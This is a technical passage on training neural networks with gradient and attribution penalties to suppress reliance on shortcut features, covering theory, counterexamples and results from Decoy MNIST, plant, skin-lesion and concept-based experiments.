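and penalise the squared slope in s. Where the unit is active, the penalty is (w₁w₂)². Its derivative is 2w₁w₂² for w₁ and 2w₁²w₂ for w₂, so training shrinks both weights. The derivative for b is zero. Where the unit is inactive, the penalty and all three derivatives are zero, even if a slightly larger s would switch the unit on.

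Fel and colleagues show that the missing derivative for b generalises to ReLU networks of any depth, where a penalty on the output's slope has zero derivative with respect to the constants added in each layer. Those constants help determine where the kinks lie, so the penalty flattens the linear piece that contains a training example but does not depend on how near the next piece is. Etmann also points out that the penalised loss jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and argues that these jumps cause little trouble for training in practice.

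### What the original experiments found

Ross and colleagues used small networks with two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units, on datasets whose misleading features they knew or had planted. The simplest dataset contained images of 5 × 5 pixels. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours, while in the other class neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every image, and networks trained in the ordinary way always learned the corner rule.

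Masking the corners made the networks learn the other rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. At intermediate penalty strengths, the networks used a mixture of the two rules.

For a second test, the researchers combined measurements of iris flowers with measurements of breast tumours, so that each example had 4 flower features and 30 tumour features, and both sets predicted the label. Average accuracy was 92%, but fell to 81% when they removed the flower features from the test data. Networks trained with a mask on the flower features had almost exactly the same accuracy with and without them.

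The third dataset, Decoy MNIST, has become a common test for such methods. Each image of a handwritten digit has a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. With a mask on the squares, test accuracy rose to 96%, the level the same network achieved on digits without squares.

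These results are better evidence than a small gradient, because the researchers removed or scrambled the shortcut itself and measured accuracy. They also show that the gradient can identify a shortcut in such networks. In a variant without expert annotation, Ross and colleagues trained a network, masked the features with the largest gradients, and trained again. One or two rounds overcame the shortcut on Decoy MNIST and on the flower and tumour data.

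The gradient penalty has worked on small networks with accurate masks, but it does not work against every shortcut. Heo and colleagues built a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image, and a model trained on it with the penalty reached only 46% accuracy on its worst digit. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), which evaluates several ways of training models with explanations, finds that they can reduce reliance on some kinds of shortcut, most clearly patches and backgrounds that are separate from the object. A model could also become more robust without its attribution maps moving towards the object, so a map that looks right is a poor measure of whether the training worked.

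### Linear readouts

The penalty is well justified when the slope is the same everywhere, as in the model f(z) = w·z + b, where training can change the weights w and the constant b but not the features z. The features could be columns of a table or the activations of a frozen network. Because the model is linear, if wₛ is the weight on the unwanted feature, the average square of each standard attribution to that feature is c·wₛ² for some positive c.

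Fel and colleagues prove what this implies for training. Let R be the task loss without the penalty, and suppose that at least one model with wₛ = 0 achieves the lowest possible R. Then, for every λ > 0, the models that minimise

R + λ·c·wₛ²

are exactly those that achieve the lowest R and have wₛ = 0. The proof is short. A model with the lowest R and wₛ = 0 has the lowest possible value of both terms, so any model that matches its total must match it on each term. The result covers all seven attributions from the linear case, including integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

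For example, let the label y be 1 or −1, let a legitimate feature x and a shortcut s both equal y, and let the loss be half the average squared error. Every model with wₓ + wₛ = 1 has zero loss, but adding any of the penalties, at any strength, selects the one with wₓ = 1 and wₛ = 0.

The theorem requires the shortcut to vary in the data, the readout to be linear and the features to stay fixed. If training can change the features as well, a network can move the unwanted information to where the penalty does not apply. The theorem also requires the shortcut to be dispensable, which fails if the shortcut predicts the label better than everything else. Suppose that x equals y plus noise of variance 1, while s still equals y. Minimising the penalised loss then gives

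wₛ = 1/(1 + 4λc), wₓ = 2λc/(1 + 4λc).

With λc = 1, the weights are 0.2 on the shortcut and 0.4 on x. With λc = 10, they are 0.02 and 0.49. The shortcut keeps some weight at any finite penalty strength. Penalising two attributions with different values of c produces different models unless the developer adjusts λ to compensate.

### A zero penalty with full dependence

For a nonlinear model, the penalty can be zero although the output depends entirely on the shortcut. Suppose that a shortcut s, always 0 or 1, equals the label in the training data, and that the model computes the cubic from the earlier example of a recorded gender,

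f(s) = 3s² − 2s³.

Suppose a model fits the labels perfectly using the unwanted feature, but its slope with respect to that feature is zero at both of the feature's values. The penalty is then zero for every training example. A model that uses only a legitimate feature also fits the labels perfectly with zero penalty, so the first two terms of the loss are the same for both models.

A ReLU network needs only two hidden units to do the same:

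f(s) = 2·ReLU(s − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(s − 0.75).

This function is 0 up to s = 0.25, rises to 1 at s = 0.75 and stays there. At s = 0 both units are inactive, and at s = 1 their slopes cancel, so the gradient with respect to s is zero at both points. The penalty is therefore at its minimum and does not change the weights.

How large a change can hide in this way depends on the curvature. Let g(t) be the output as the shortcut moves a distance t from its first value towards its second, which lies a distance d away, with everything else fixed. Suppose that g′(0) = g′(d) = 0 and that the second derivative never exceeds L in size. The slope starts at zero and can grow by at most L per unit of distance, so |g′(t)| ≤ L·t. It also has to be back at zero by the end, so |g′(t)| ≤ L·(d − t). The smaller of these limits forms a triangle with base d and height L·d/2, and the change in output can't exceed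 its area:

|g(d) − g(0)| ≤ L·d²/4.

A function reaches this limit if it bends upwards at rate L for the first half of the distance and downwards at rate L for the second half. Hiding a change of 1 between s = 0 and s = 1 therefore requires a maximum curvature of at least 4. The cubic above has a maximum curvature of 6, which would allow a change of up to 1.5. If the slopes at the two ends are at most ε instead of zero, the limit rises by ε·d.

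Under this bound, smoothing a model makes the penalty more effective, because halving L halves the largest change the penalty can miss. More varied training data also help. If the shortcut's values in the data are evenly spaced and divide the distance d into k steps, and the slope is zero at each value, the limit for the whole distance falls to L·d²/(4k).

This may be one reason why the penalty worked on Decoy MNIST, where the ten shades are 25 grey levels apart, or about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model used only the shade and had zero slope at every shade in the training data. To change a logit by 5 between two neighbouring shades, it would need a slope of at least 51 somewhere between them. For a feature that jumps from 0 to 1, a slope of 5 would be enough.

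The bound requires a zero slope at both ends of the change, with all other features held fixed, and confounded data usually violate this condition. If a particular bird appears in the training data only over water, the penalty controls the slope for the image over water but not for the same bird over land. With a zero slope at only one end, the bound doubles to L·d²/2.

Penalising the curvature directly seems the natural remedy. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, compared gradient and Hessian penalties on a two-dimensional problem, using a network with ten hidden units. When the gradient penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy, training found places where the gradient could be zero, usually near the edges of the data. The Hessian penalty gave flatter and wider decision boundaries without this problem.

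The exact Hessian takes too much computation for large images, but Ross describes an estimate that needs less. It adds noise with standard deviation σ to the input and divides the squared change in the gradient by σ².

A curvature penalty at the training inputs alone would leave a similar gap, however. The function

f(s) = 6s⁵ − 15s⁴ + 10s³

also rises from 0 to 1, but its first and second derivatives are both zero at s = 0 and s = 1. Adding further derivatives only calls for a polynomial of higher degree. What matters is the slope between the training values, and for this reason *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) penalises attributions throughout a ball around each training example.

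### How smooth the model has to be

Heo and colleagues set out to prove that a gradient penalty needs strong smoothing. They analysed a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that one can update with observations to obtain a fitted function. Their inputs have two features, of which x₂ is the shortcut, and the correlation between the outputs at two inputs x and x̃ is

exp(−½·[(x₁ − x̃₁)²/θ₁² + (x₂ − x̃₂)²/θ₂²]).

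The length scales θ₁ and θ₂ set how much a feature must change before the output becomes nearly unrelated to its earlier value, so functions with longer length scales are smoother. Both values of 1/θ² come from the same Gamma distribution, with mean α/β.

The fitted function has to match the labels and have zero slope in x₂ at every training example, which represents a gradient penalty that has fully succeeded. The theorem states that raising the shortcut by δ still changes the output by

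f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ (2δα/β)·Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵),

where Θ stands for a quantity that grows like the expression in brackets. To make the right-hand side small for a given δ, one has to make α/β small, and that means assuming very smooth functions from the start.

The inequality is more convincing as an argument about scaling than as a guarantee. Its hidden constants must depend on the labels, because if every label is 0, the fitted function is 0 everywhere and changing x₂ has no effect. The proof also assumes that δ is small compared with the distance to every training example along x₂, and it treats some coefficients as fixed although they depend on the length scales.

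A case with two training examples can be solved exactly, and it supports the main point. The input (1, 1) has the label 1 and (−1, −1) has the label −1, so either feature predicts the label. The model must have zero slope in the shortcut, x₂, at both examples, and both features have the same length scale θ. The test input is (1, −1), which is the first example with the shortcut flipped.

| Length scale θ | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, −1) | Effect of the flip |
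|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Without the condition on the slopes, the output at (1, −1) is 0 and the flip has an effect of 1 at every length scale. Setting the slopes to zero therefore barely reduces the effect at θ = 1 but removes nearly all of it at θ = 8. This agrees with the curvature bound, because the typical second derivative of a function drawn from this process is √3/θ², which falls from 1.7 at θ = 1 to 0.03 at θ = 8.

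Long length scales also prevent the model from following fine patterns in the legitimate feature. Smoothing only along the shortcut would avoid this problem. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that separate priors for the two features would allow this in a Gaussian process, but a neural network usually has only general controls such as weight decay.

The Gaussian process also restricts the result because its functions have derivatives of every order and are equally smooth everywhere, whereas a ReLU network has kinks and can be flat in one region and steep in another. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Heo and colleagues show separately that if the masked slopes are zero at every training example, the effect of changing the masked features has an upper bound proportional to the sum of the squared weights. But the slope of such a network never exceeds half that sum, whatever it is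 at the training examples, so the bound comes from small weights rather than from the gradient penalty.

The researchers tested the argument by training a three-layer network on points in a plane, with the shortcut on the vertical axis. A model that ignores the shortcut has a vertical decision boundary. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved in between, so the predicted class still depended on the shortcut. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. Training can therefore find the kind of solution that the cubic illustrates, but a single picture of one small dataset doesn't show how often this happens.

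The penalty may smooth the model too much. Shrinking all the slopes also shrinks the masked ones, so a network can lower the penalty without relying any less on the shortcut relative to other features. Heo and colleagues found signs of this on their version of Decoy MNIST, where the gradient on the decoy became tiny but was still about a quarter as large as the gradient on the digit.

### Which quantity to differentiate

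A classifier has several outputs whose slopes one could penalise, and these slopes behave very differently. Suppose there are two classes, the true class has probability p, and its logit has slope 1 with respect to the shortcut while the other logit is fixed at 0. The chain rule then gives the slopes of the other outputs.

| Quantity | Slope in the shortcut | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
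| Logit of the true class | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of the true class | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Cross-entropy | −(1 − p) | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Sum of both log-probabilities | 1 − 2p | 0 | −0.98 |

Squaring the gradient makes the penalty fall faster as the model becomes more confident. When the probability p of the correct class rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the squared slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit falls from 0.25 to 0.0001, although the logit is as sensitive to the shortcut as before.

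Fel and colleagues make a related criticism of penalising the loss gradient. For a linear model with squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the shortcut is the prediction error times the shortcut's weight, wₛ. The penalty is therefore wₛ² times the average squared error, and it vanishes whenever the model fits the training data exactly, even if the model uses only the shortcut. Fel and colleagues attribute this penalty to Ross and colleagues, but the formula in Ross and colleagues' 2017 paper differentiates the sum of the log-probabilities over all classes. Ross's thesis compares the two methods and explains that double backpropagation is the one that penalises the loss gradient.

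The difference matters for confident models. Suppose a legitimate feature x and a shortcut s both equal 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the log-odds of the first class are 5x + 5s. The true class then has probability 0.99995 in every training example. The penalty on the loss gradient is 0.00000005, while the penalty on the summed log-probabilities is 25. If the log-odds are 10x instead, the probabilities are the same and both penalties are zero. Only the summed version pushes training strongly from the first model towards the second.

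Summing the log-probabilities creates a gap elsewhere. With K classes, the gradient of the sum is

Σₖ ∇fₖ − K·Σₖ pₖ·∇fₖ,

where fₖ is the logit of class k. It is zero whenever all the classes are equally likely. With two classes, this happens exactly on the decision boundary, where the smallest change to the shortcut can alter the predicted class. It is also roughly the state of an untrained network, so the penalty starts out weak and grows as the network becomes confident.

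Suppose the shortcut is the only feature and the log-odds are w·s. With λ₁ = 1,000, minimising the cross-entropy plus the penalty on the summed log-probabilities leaves w at about 0.08. If the penalty is on the loss gradient instead, the total has a minimum at a w of about 0.001. Either weight still classifies every training example correctly, because the predicted class depends only on the sign of w·s.

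The gap in the loss-gradient penalty may matter less in practice than the formula suggests. In the same one-feature model, the penalty before multiplication by λ₁ is (1 − p)²·w², which peaks at about 0.08 when w is 1.3 and approaches zero as w grows. With λ₁ = 1,000 the peak is 78, while the cross-entropy is only 0.69 at w = 0, so training that starts from small weights is unlikely to get past the peak. This may be why Ross and colleagues got comparable results when they penalised the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability alone, which also vanishes for confident predictions. They preferred the sum of log-probabilities over all classes because it was slightly more stable.

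A penalty on the log-odds would avoid both gaps, because the slope of the log-odds doesn't shrink at any probability. It would also be unaffected by terms that every logit shares. But with two classes, the slope of each quantity in the table equals the slope of the log-odds times a factor that depends only on p. If the log-odds follow a curve like 3s² − 2s³, which has zero slope at both values of the shortcut, all four penalties are zero.

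## Penalties over a region instead of a single point

A gradient penalty at the training examples does not control the gradient between them. One remedy is to change the masked features during training and require the model to still give the right label. Another is to apply the gradient penalty throughout a region around each example.

### Training on changed examples

Let m be the mask, with 1 for an irrelevant feature and 0 for a relevant one, and let κ be the largest permitted change in any masked feature. For each example x with label y, Heo and colleagues minimise

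ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε⊙m), y), over all ε with every |εⱼ| ≤ κ.

Here ℓ is the usual training loss and α weights the second term. The symbol ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the relevant features do not change. No formula gives this maximum for a deep network, so the researchers tried three substitutes.

Avg-Ex replaces the maximum with the average loss over a few random changes drawn from a Gaussian distribution. This is simple, but random changes rarely come close to the worst one.

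PGD-Ex searches for the worst change by projected gradient descent, a standard way of attacking classifiers. It moves the masked features a step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any feature that has left the permitted range to the edge of it, and repeats this seven times. The search relies on local slopes, just as the gradient penalty does. The two-unit network from the previous section,

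f(s) = 2·ReLU(s − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(s − 0.75),

has zero slope at s = 0, so a search that starts there never moves, although the output at s = 1 is different. A random starting point can avoid this trap, but nothing guarantees that the search finds the worst change.

IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation to calculate limits that the output cannot exceed under any permitted change. It gives each masked feature an interval instead of a number and passes the intervals through the layers. If s lies between −1 and 1, the first unit of the network above outputs between 0 and 0.75, and the second between 0 and 0.25. The calculated limits on the output are therefore 2·0 − 2·0.25 = −0.5 and 2·0.75 − 2·0 = 1.5. The true range is 0 to 1. The limits are valid but loose because the calculation does not account for both units depending on the same s.

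The training loss then combines the lowest possible logit of the correct class with the highest possible logits of the other classes, so it is small only if no permitted change can alter the classification. The bounds get looser with each layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for small networks.

All three substitutes depend on κ. Suppose the shortcut s takes the values 0 and 1 and κ is 0.4. The function 5·ReLU(s − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(s − 0.6) gives the right label after every permitted change, yet it depends entirely on s. Once κ reaches 0.5, the ranges around the two values meet, and no function of s alone can fit both labels throughout.

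### Coverage

Heo and colleagues' second theorem uses the same kind of Gaussian process as their first, with the shortcut as feature x₂. After robust training, they state, changing the shortcut by δ has a limited effect:

|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C·(α/β)·δ_max·f_max.

As before, α/β is small for smooth functions. δ_max is the largest change in the shortcut, and f_max is the largest output. An input is covered if the trained model's loss there is below a small threshold. C, called coverage, is the greatest distance along the shortcut from any input to the nearest covered one, so a low value is good.

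The proof compares inputs with the same x₁, so the legitimate feature must stay fixed when C is measured. For an example with s = 0, where s can range from 0 to 1, C is 1 if training gives the right output only at s = 0. If the output is also right for every s up to 0.4, C is 0.6, and if it is right over the whole range, C is 0. Better training can therefore also reduce the effect of the shortcut here, whereas under the first theorem only a smoother model could.

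The idea is sound, but the inequality isn't valid in general. Its proof limits the slope to δ_max·f_max/θ². A curve that rises from −1 to 1 as a feature goes from −1 to 1 has an average slope of 1 at any length scale, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 when θ = 2. The theorem also allows no change in output when C is zero, although a small loss still permits small differences.

A simpler argument avoids both problems. Suppose that the slope along the shortcut never exceeds S, and that the output at covered inputs is within η of the label. Then the outputs at any two values of the shortcut, with everything else fixed, differ by at most

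2·(S·C + η).

Smoothness now matters only for crossing the gaps between covered inputs.

### Many irrelevant features

Robust training can still fail when the shortcut is spread over many features. Heo and colleagues' Proposition 1 considers a linear model with D irrelevant features, each exactly equal to the label y, and one relevant feature equal to y plus noise of variance 1/K. With Avg-Ex and random changes of variance 1, the fitted weights are

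1/(D + K) for each irrelevant feature, and K/(D + K) for the relevant one.

For K = 10, the relevant feature's weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature, 0.5 with ten, and 0.025 with 392 (half the pixels in a 28 × 28 image). Independent random changes cancel out across the copies, so the copies' average still predicts the label accurately. The proof leaves out the loss on the unchanged examples. Including it would reduce the relevant feature's weight further.

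Heo and colleagues use this result to motivate combining robust training with a gradient penalty, but a gradient penalty has the same weakness here. For a linear model with squared error, averaging over random changes of variance σ² gives

average of (w·(x + ε⊙m) − y)² = (w·x − y)² + σ²·Σⱼ mⱼwⱼ².

The extra term is exactly a penalty on the squared masked gradient. If a total weight W is spread evenly over D features, the sum of squares is W²/D, which shrinks as D grows.

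The worst change instead moves all the copies in the same direction and alters the output by κ·W, however many copies there are. In a linear model, PGD-Ex can find this change exactly. Proposition 1 is therefore an argument against random changes, not against worst-case training. For nonlinear networks, Heo and colleagues attribute the weakness to how hard the maximisation is to solve when many features can change at once.

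### Decoys, leaves and skin lesions

The experiments measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group of examples where a model does worst. In Heo and colleagues' version of Decoy MNIST, the groups are the ten digits. The plant dataset contains photographs of healthy and diseased leaves. Networks had learned to use the background in these photographs, and the test images have a uniform background. In the skin-lesion dataset, about half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancerous ones do. The table shows averages and standard deviations over three training runs, in per cent.

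| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plant | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 ± 5.4 | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 55.9 ± 2.3 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 ± 1.1 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 60.2 ± 7.4 |
| Random changes (Avg-Ex) | 19.5 ± 1.4 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 55.2 ± 6.6 |
| Worst-case search (PGD-Ex) | 51.4 ± 0.3 | 78.5 ± 0.3 | 64.4 ± 4.3 |
| Interval bounds (IBP-Ex) | 47.6 ± 2.0 | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 64.2 ± 1.2 |
| Search + gradient penalty | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 76.7 ± 2.8 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |
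| Intervals + gradient penalty | 95.0 ± 0.6 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 65.2 ± 1.8 |

On Decoy MNIST, the combinations did about twice as well as any single method. The gradients help explain why. The penalty alone shrank the gradients on both the decoy and the digit, leaving a median of 0.0023 on the decoy and a decoy-to-digit ratio of 0.26. With interval bounds alone, these figures were 6.7 and 0.05, so the network relied mainly on the digit but still responded considerably to the decoy. Combining the two methods reduced both figures.

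A test on six ImageNet classes also suggests that the penalty smooths too much. The penalty alone lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, whereas a model trained with both the penalty and worst-case search reached 94.6% and depended less on the irrelevant regions.

The advantage of combining methods is much smaller on the other two datasets. For plants, worst-case search did slightly better without the penalty. For skin lesions, many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, and every method that raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch lowered it on cancerous ones. Search plus penalty raised accuracy on the harmless lesions from 55.9% to 69.6% but lowered it on cancerous ones from 79.6% to 70.4%. The penalty alone lowered accuracy on cancerous lesions to 63.2%.

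Heo and colleagues also tested the finite change directly by painting over the patches in the average colour. Accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with worst-case search and from 98.5% to 81.6% for networks trained with the interval method. The standard deviations were about 17 points, so it is uncertain which method reduced reliance on the patches more, but both kinds of network evidently still used them.

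Worst-group accuracy depended heavily on the size of the region. With search plus penalty on Decoy MNIST, it was 30.0% for κ = 0.1, 91.3% for κ = 1, 95.8% for κ = 3 and 86.3% for κ = 5. Heo and colleagues selected their settings using validation images in which the decoy no longer matched the digit. A developer whose data all contain the shortcut has no such images, and selecting settings by ordinary validation accuracy would favour a model that uses the shortcut.

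### Bounding the gradient over a region

The other remedy keeps the penalty on gradients but removes the gaps between the points where it applies. Suppose that the masked part of the gradient is never longer than G when the masked features move by a distance of up to ε from x. By the mean value theorem,

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ G·‖δ‖

for every such change δ. This holds however sharply the function bends.

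*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, by Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, proposes a method based on such a limit. The method, R4 (short for "robustly right for the right reasons"), adds this term to the training loss:

λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m⊙ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε.

The paper justifies the term with a Taylor expansion of f. It assumes that a bound of G on the gradient also bounds the Hessian by G, and concludes that the output changes by at most G·ε·(1 + ε/2). This assumption doesn't hold in general. For example, the slope of 0.01·sin(1000x) never exceeds 10, but its second derivative reaches 10,000. The conclusion still holds because the mean value theorem directly gives the smaller bound G·ε.

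The paper also argues that R4 handles large numbers of features better than IBP-Ex. For a linear model whose output changes by at most τ within the region, the paper derives an upper bound of √k·τ/ε on the length of the weight vector for k irrelevant features. This bound grows with k only because the derivation changes one feature at a time. Changing all of them together gives a bound of τ/ε, which doesn't depend on k, so this argument doesn't establish an advantage for R4.

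Finding G exactly is impractical for a large network, but interval arithmetic can give an upper limit. Wicker, Heo and colleagues extended this technique from the forward pass to the backward pass in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022). If s lies between 0 and 1 in the two-unit network, each unit may be on or off, so the method bounds each slope between 0 and 1. The gradient is twice the first slope minus twice the second, so the method bounds it between −2 and 2. The true gradient is always 0 or 2, because the second unit is never on while the first is off. If s lies between 0 and 0.2, both units are certain to be off, and the method proves that the gradient is exactly zero.

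In a larger network, the backward pass multiplies matrices whose entries are intervals. If A and B have centres A₀ and B₀ and half-widths Aᵣ and Bᵣ, every possible product lies within

A₀B₀ ± (|A₀|Bᵣ + Aᵣ|B₀| + AᵣBᵣ).

The calculation takes about as much computation as four forward passes. Its basic form requires activation functions that never decrease and layers that only multiply by weights and add constants, which rules out attention layers.

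Wicker and colleagues wanted to prevent attackers from changing a model's explanation. They therefore call a gradient robust if, for each feature i, its largest and smallest values over the region differ by at most a chosen δᵢ. If the gradient for a shortcut feature is 5 everywhere, it passes this test because the difference is zero.

### The three versions of R4

R4 comes in three versions that resemble those of Heo and colleagues. Rand-R4 computes the gradient at random points in the region, and Adv-R4 searches the region for an extreme gradient. Both can underestimate the true maximum. Cert-R4 uses interval arithmetic to calculate an upper limit, which overestimates the maximum.

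For images, however, the paper writes all three in terms of the difference between the gradient at x and the gradient elsewhere in the region, as in the work on stable explanations, rather than the quantity in the R4 objective. For f(s) = 5s, this difference is zero at every point, so the penalty is zero even though the output depends entirely on s. A model could even use the shortcut in Decoy MNIST without being penalized. If the shades are numbered from 0 to 9, the logits k·s − k²/2 for k = 0 to 9 are linear in the shade s, and the largest is always the one whose k equals s.

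Adding the ordinary gradient penalty would close this gap, because G can't exceed the length of the masked gradient at x plus the largest difference. The sampled version for text penalises the gradients themselves, as the objective requires. For images, it is unclear from the printed formulas whether training reduced large gradients or only unstable ones.

Adv-R4 has a further problem if f is a logit of a ReLU network. The gradient of f is then constant on each linear piece, so its derivative is zero there and gives the search no direction.

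The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, from the paper's own experiments, with standard deviations over training runs. Decoy DERM consists of skin images with a coloured patch in one corner.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Plant | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 52.5 ± 10.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 64.8 ± 20.6 | 63.0 ± 4.1 |
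| Intervals + gradient penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 5.6 | 76.0 ± 5.1 | 70.9 ± 2.1 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 66.5 ± 29.2 | 78.2 ± 4.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 79.2 ± 5.7 | 66.7 ± 1.9 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | 82.3 ± 1.1 | 71.5 ± 9.2 |

Cert-R4 was clearly ahead on Decoy MNIST and had the highest average on Decoy DERM and the plant data. The other two versions were less consistent. Rand-R4 had the best average on skin lesions, but its standard deviation on the plant data was 29 points. On film reviews with inserted words, for which the paper has no interval version, worst-group accuracy was 83.0% ± 12.3 with Adv-R4 and 64.7% ± 19.7 with the gradient penalty.

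The Decoy MNIST figures are not comparable with those of Heo and colleagues, because the networks differ and the decoy here is a small patch in one corner, whereas theirs fills half the image. The small patch should be easier to ignore, yet intervals plus penalty did worse on it (88.1%) than Heo and colleagues reported for the large decoy (95.0%). Tuning and network design therefore affect the results at least as much as some of the differences between methods.

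Weight decay may explain part of the older methods' success. When the researchers removed masks from the Decoy MNIST training data but kept the weight decay that had worked best, worst-group accuracy hardly changed for the methods that used weight decay. It fell when they changed the weight decay instead. Cert-R4, which they trained without weight decay on this dataset, failed only when no masks were left. But its accuracy dropped quickly when they changed the number of layers, so it may need retuning for every new network.

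### Smooth activation functions

A penalty at the training points alone can work surprisingly well if the network is smooth. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalised the gradient of the loss over all pixels of ImageNet images, without masks. They aimed to protect classifiers against attacks that change each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range.

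A vision transformer trained with the penalty classified 51.6% of attacked images correctly, compared with 56.1% after adversarial training and 0% after ordinary training. Training with the penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training. On unaltered images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks were both about 77% accurate, compared with 84% for ordinary training.

Smooth activation functions were essential for the penalty to work well. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty had 6.8% accuracy under attack with ReLU units and 30.0% with GELU units. With adversarial training, the accuracies were 31.6% and 32.6%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that a ReLU network's gradient jumps at the kinks, so gradient descent may fail to reduce a penalty on that gradient. In a smooth network, the gradient begins to change before the input reaches a kink, which gives training some information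 about nearby points.

This is evidence that gradient penalties don't always need a search over a region, but it concerns very small changes. A shift of 4/255 is about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, while neighbouring shades in the original Decoy MNIST are about 0.1 apart, and removing a patch can change its pixels by much more. The curvature bound for a zero slope at one end is ½·L·d², so a change 60 times as large can have an effect 3,600 times as large.

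### Cost, masks and the choice of region

On the skin-lesion data, training with the gradient penalty takes 2.3 times as long as ordinary training. Heo and colleagues measured 2.2 times as long for interval bounds, 3.5 for interval bounds plus the penalty, 4.9 for worst-case search and 7.0 for search plus the penalty. Interval bounds are therefore the fastest way to cover a region, provided that the network is small enough for the bounds to be useful.

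Reducing curvature everywhere is an alternative that needs no masks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) estimate that an explicit curvature penalty takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. They found that a larger learning rate also makes gradients more stable, with almost no extra computation. But reducing curvature everywhere doesn't specifically target the shortcut, and it also smooths the model's response to legitimate features.

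*Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* addresses the opposite problem, the loss of useful gradients. The 2026 paper penalises the gradients on irrelevant parts of a graph as a share of all the gradients, so shrinking every gradient equally does not reduce the penalty. A model can still lower this share by increasing its response to relevant features without changing its response to the shortcut. The penalty also applies only at the training inputs.

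Evidence from late 2026 favours changing the input over penalising the gradient. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added three kinds of shortcut: a coloured patch, a background linked to the class, and a tint over the whole image. When the shortcut no longer matched the class, penalties on attributions improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, while training on extra copies that showed only the object improved it by up to 4.8 points. Each copy makes a single large change to the masked features, and training on it requires no search or second derivatives.

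The gains were smaller and less consistent for the tint, because no mask can separate it from the object. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) combines adversarial training with guidance on explanations, and its theory likewise assumes that every input splits into object and background features.

When masks can be made, their accuracy can matter more than their number. In the R4 experiments, masks that were too small did little harm, but oversized masks did the most damage because they also suppressed features the network needed. The paper reports that R4 can work with masks on only 20% of the training examples.

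Masks also limit which changes a network sees in training. In the skin-lesion data, only the harmless lesions with a patch have masks, so none of these methods trains on a cancerous lesion with a patch added. A network that labels a lesion harmless whenever it looks harmless or has a patch beside it could still give the right label after every change the masks allow. Worst-group accuracy can't reveal this mistake, because the test images don't include cancerous lesions with patches either.

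## Penalising dependence on concepts inside a network

Some unwanted features can't be masked, such as a tint over a whole image or a chatbot's tendency to give in when a user objects. Developers can still penalise a model's dependence on such a concept if they can find it in the model's internal activations.

### Encoder, readout and concept

Choose a layer and split the network there. The layers up to that point form the encoder, which turns an input x into a list of activations z. The remaining layers form the readout s, which turns z into a score such as a logit. Suppose that the activations move along a direction v, of length 1, when the concept changes. The number a = v·z then measures how much of the concept z contains, and the slope of the readout in the concept is

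v·∇s(z) = Σᵢ vᵢ·∂ᵢs(z).

Penalising the square of this slope treats a like an input feature.

*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) applied such a penalty to image classifiers. The shortcuts included extra brightness in hand X-rays, a message hidden in the last binary digit of the pixel values of skin images, and collars in a set of portraits where people with collars were rarely blonde. The method needs only a label for whether each image contains the shortcut, not a mask. It freezes the encoder and retrains the readout, so the direction continues to represent the shortcut.

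With several classes, adding the slopes before squaring would let a slope of 1 for one class cancel a slope of −1 for another. Dreyer and colleagues instead give each class a random sign for every example. If the signs are independent, the average penalty equals the sum of the squared slopes. A developer can also penalise a single class and leave the others free to use the concept.

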